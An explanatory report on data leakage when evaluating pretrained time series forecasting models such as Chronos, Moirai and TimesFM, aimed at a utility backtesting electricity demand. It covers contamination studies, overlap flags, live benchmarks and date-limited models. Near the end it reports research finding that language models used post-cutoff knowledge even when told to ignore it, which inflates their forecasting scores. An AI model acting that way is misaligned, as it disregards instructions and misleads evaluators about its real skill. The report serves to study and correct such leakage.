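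Overlaps between pretraining and test data are hard to find when datasets have been renamed or rescaled. A dataset called Elecdemand, for example, is part of the Australian data divided by 1,000. The electricity data in the TACTiS benchmark also circulate under several names, and the pretraining data for Chronos-2, Amazon's foundation model, include a dataset listed as "Electricity". A good score for Chronos-2 on the TACTiS electricity schedule would be hard to interpret because the model may have seen the test data in pretraining.

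In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for overlaps that developers haven't documented. They fine-tune a model briefly on a suspect dataset and measure how fast its error falls and how much its parameters change. A model already trained on the data should improve quickly with little change to its parameters. Easy data can produce the same pattern, so they compare the model with others that weren't trained on the dataset. This worked better than ten methods adapted from research on language models, but they had to judge success by the developers' documentation, which is incomplete.

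### How much seeing the test data helps

An experiment by Aksu and colleagues (2024), who built the GIFT-Eval benchmark, gives the largest estimates. They retrained a foundation model called Moirai without the benchmark's test data and compared it with the original, which had been trained on a small part of that data. According to Meyer and colleagues, the original's percentage error was lower by an average of 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long ones. For the largest version of the model, the average gap was 34 points.

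Those averages may be misleading. Six pairs of results appear twice in the summary, under two different datasets, which looks like a copying mistake. Nearly two thirds of the large model's gap comes from three of its twelve comparisons, in which the retrained model's errors were between 118 and 169 per cent. That suggests the retrained model failed in those three, regardless of whether the original had memorised the test data. Across all 36 comparisons, the median gap is about 10 points. The original and retrained models were also trained on different collections of data, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the test data.

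Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, avoided retraining. The training files of the original Chronos model contain daily rainfall from some American gauges but not others in the same network. They took 299 576-day stretches from gauges in the files and 300 from gauges outside them, all from 2010 to 2014, and checked the first group value by value.

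Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had seen. Those gauges seem to be harder to forecast, because five models from other developers, whose published sources don't include them, also did worse on them. After allowing for the difference in difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that having seen a gauge reduced the model's loss by at most 5 to 6 per cent, which would mean giving the true values about 10 per cent more probability. The study could reliably have detected only a benefit of 11.5 per cent or more, so the limit is this low partly because the estimated effect happened to be in the opposite direction.

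The researchers then added copies of rainfall records to a small training set and counted how many times a model had to train on a record before forecasting it noticeably better. A Chronos model with 46 million parameters needed about 20 times, and one with 709 million needed 8 to 10. An early TimesFM model needed 9 or 10, while the smallest Moirai model showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training used each day of a gauge's record only about once, which would explain why it gained so little.

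The Moirai result is hard to reconcile with the gaps that Aksu and colleagues found, although theirs were also smallest, about 4 points, for the small model. Rainfall is also an unusual test, because no rain fell on 73 per cent of days. For a utility, the safest reading is that the benefit depends on the model and on how often it was trained on the data, and that nobody has measured the benefit as carefully for electricity demand.

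### Other series from the same period

Leakage can affect a backtest on a utility's demand data even if the utility has never published that data. A model trained on neighbouring utilities' data through 2025 has already been trained on the effects of the summer 2025 heatwaves. This is the second kind of leakage, and the experiments on Madrid's metro and the 2020 stock market crash showed that it can lower errors considerably.

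Meyer and colleagues point to a possible data leak in existing benchmarks. Moirai and three other models were trained on a collection that includes Melbourne's weather up to May 2021. The test period for Melbourne's pedestrian counts is the end of April 2020, so the models may encode information about the weather on the test days. It is unknown whether this improves their forecasts.

The rain-gauge comparison can't resolve the question either, because gauges outside the training files recorded many of the same storms as gauges inside them, so both groups benefit from this kind of leakage. In the planting experiment, Yang and colleagues also tried near-copies of a record and blends of it with other records. TimesFM clearly learned from the near-copies after 40 exposures and from the blends after 20. The other models showed weak signs of learning from them or none.

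### Familiar kinds of series

Even a test on entirely new data can favour some models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 methods on forecasts starting on 1 January 2026. The best pretrained model beat the best classical method by 17 to 28 per cent on Wikipedia page views and by about 12 per cent on weather and air quality. It lost by 11 per cent on Danish electricity data, and no method did reliably better than another on exchange rates.

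Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on each series, the TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 better on the other series. This advantage breaks no ordering rule, since someone forecasting page views in January 2026 could have used the same knowledge. But a high score on Wikipedia is poor evidence of how well a model would forecast a factory's electricity demand.

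TimesFM-3 wasn't published before the test period, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model was. Their main finding still holds, because TimesFM-3's declared Wikipedia data stop in 2023 and TimesFM-2.5 did almost as well. However, the study has only one forecast origin per dataset, so the chosen date may be unrepresentative.

### Declared data and overlap flags

The easiest remedy is to ask developers what they trained on. GIFT-Eval marks models whose developers report an overlap with its test data. *fev-bench* replaces such a model's scores on the affected tasks with those of another pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt. Dropping those tasks from the benchmark wouldn't work well, because the set of affected tasks would change as new models arrived.

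*TS-ICL* (2026) cites overlaps on fev-bench of 28 per cent for Moirai-2.0 and 10 per cent for TimesFM-2.5, and leaves both out of its main comparison. If Chronos-Bolt's results replaced the overlapping ones, they would make up more than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's results. Such replacement lowers the score of a model that is better than Chronos-Bolt and raises the score of a worse one.

Flags give developers a reason to keep test data out of training. Google Research kept datasets that overlap with fev-bench out of TimesFM-3's training collection. Jain and Sen report that the model ranks first among pretrained models on the fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and TIME benchmarks. But flags depend on honest and complete reports, and they don't cover related series from the same period.

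### Testing after the release date

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data and testing models only on data from after the latest training cut-off among the models being compared. This deals with both kinds of leakage, but it leaves very little data for testing a recently released model.

Nicolaysen fixed and timestamped his analysis plan before making any forecasts with the foundation models. He tested them on data from 2025 and again on data from the two weeks after Timestral's release. The table gives each model's advantage over SARIMA, in percentage points of error, and the smallest difference that each test could reliably detect, by his calculation.

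| | 2025 (361 origins) | After release (14 origins) |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Smallest detectable difference | 0.41 | 2.99 |

The advantages after release are similar to those in 2025, which is mildly reassuring. But Nicolaysen had to report all of them as undetermined under the rule he had fixed in advance. By his formula, he would need about 42 daily origins to detect an advantage of 1.35 points and about 75 to detect one of 0.95, the smallest he found on the 2025 data. The rule may have been too strict, because he based it on differences between two older models, and some of the later results looked significant in an ordinary test. That test isn't reliable either, with 14 overlapping four-day forecasts.

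Recent data can have other problems. In one zone the series did not change during the two weeks, and in another more than half the hours were missing and had to be filled in.

A tester also can't measure leakage by comparing a model's error before and after its release. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than earlier rainfall, and that this gap was about twice the difference they were trying to explain. Nicolaysen takes the better approach of comparing the foundation model's advantage over a locally trained model in the two periods, so a change that affects both models equally cancels out.

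### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) does this for 186 energy series. In each round, participants receive the recent history and must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives, at most 15 minutes or an hour later, depending on the series.

The platform's first published ranking, however, is a replay of 2025 in which each model takes part only from its release date. Chronos-2 came first, followed by TiRex and Moirai-2.0, but their ratings were too close to separate. The ratings come from pairwise comparisons on shared rounds, so a model released late in the year can still be ranked fairly. The average errors in the same table are less comparable, because Chronos-2's covers only about the last ten weeks of the year, while TiRex's goes back to the end of May.

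*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on ten datasets for June 2026. By CRPS, Moirai-2.0 came first, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which do well on older benchmarks, came last among the foundation models. A quirk of the scoring or an unusual month seems at least as likely an explanation as leakage in the older benchmarks. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 still did well in June by squared error, and their probabilistic forecasts were about as good as Moirai-2.0's on the 2026 data that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. In the weekly rankings that followed, the two models took turns in the lead with two others.

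A utility choosing a model this week can't wait months for its own live results, but it can use existing ones as a guide and start storing its own daily forecasts now. After two or three months, it will have a clean test on its own series.

### Models limited to a stated date

Another remedy is to train a separate version of the model for each period, using only data published before that period. This restores the training cut-offs τ1, τ2 and so on. For example, the version trained through 2022 would forecast 2023, and the version trained through 2023 would forecast 2024. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends such strict cut-offs for each part of a backtest.

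Pretraining each date-limited version costs money, and the early versions have less data to learn from. The backtest may therefore measure weaker models than the one the utility plans to use. These versions are probably most useful for checking whether a suspiciously good result persists when the training data can't include the outcome.

### Language models as forecasters

People also ask general-purpose language models to predict events. The same ordering rule applies, but the model's *knowledge cut-off* takes the place of P in it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the many forms of leakage in tests of these models make reports of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

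One form of leakage is a model's memory of what happened after the forecast date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve and predicts rising inflation. The model may have inferred this from the statement or remembered it from its training data. The study compares versions of one model family with different cut-offs to see whether they do better on outcomes that their training data could have included. It also warns that macroeconomic series are too short to settle the question by comparing forecast accuracy with and without the suspect model.

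*TEMPO* (2026) found that models still used information from after the cut-off when they were told to ignore it or given a search tool with a date filter, and that search often made this leakage worse. When one model had to predict salaries, the tool found details of the actual contracts, published after the cut-off. *TEMPO* trains models to respect a cut-off, which reduced its measure of leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead adjusts the scores for leakage.

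The choice of questions can leak the answer too. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that already have answers, including "Will the central bank cut rates before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2030. A model could score well by exploiting this pattern, without any skill at forecasting interest rates. To avoid this, the tester should use questions written before the outcome was known, and choose them by their closing date, whether or not they were answered early.
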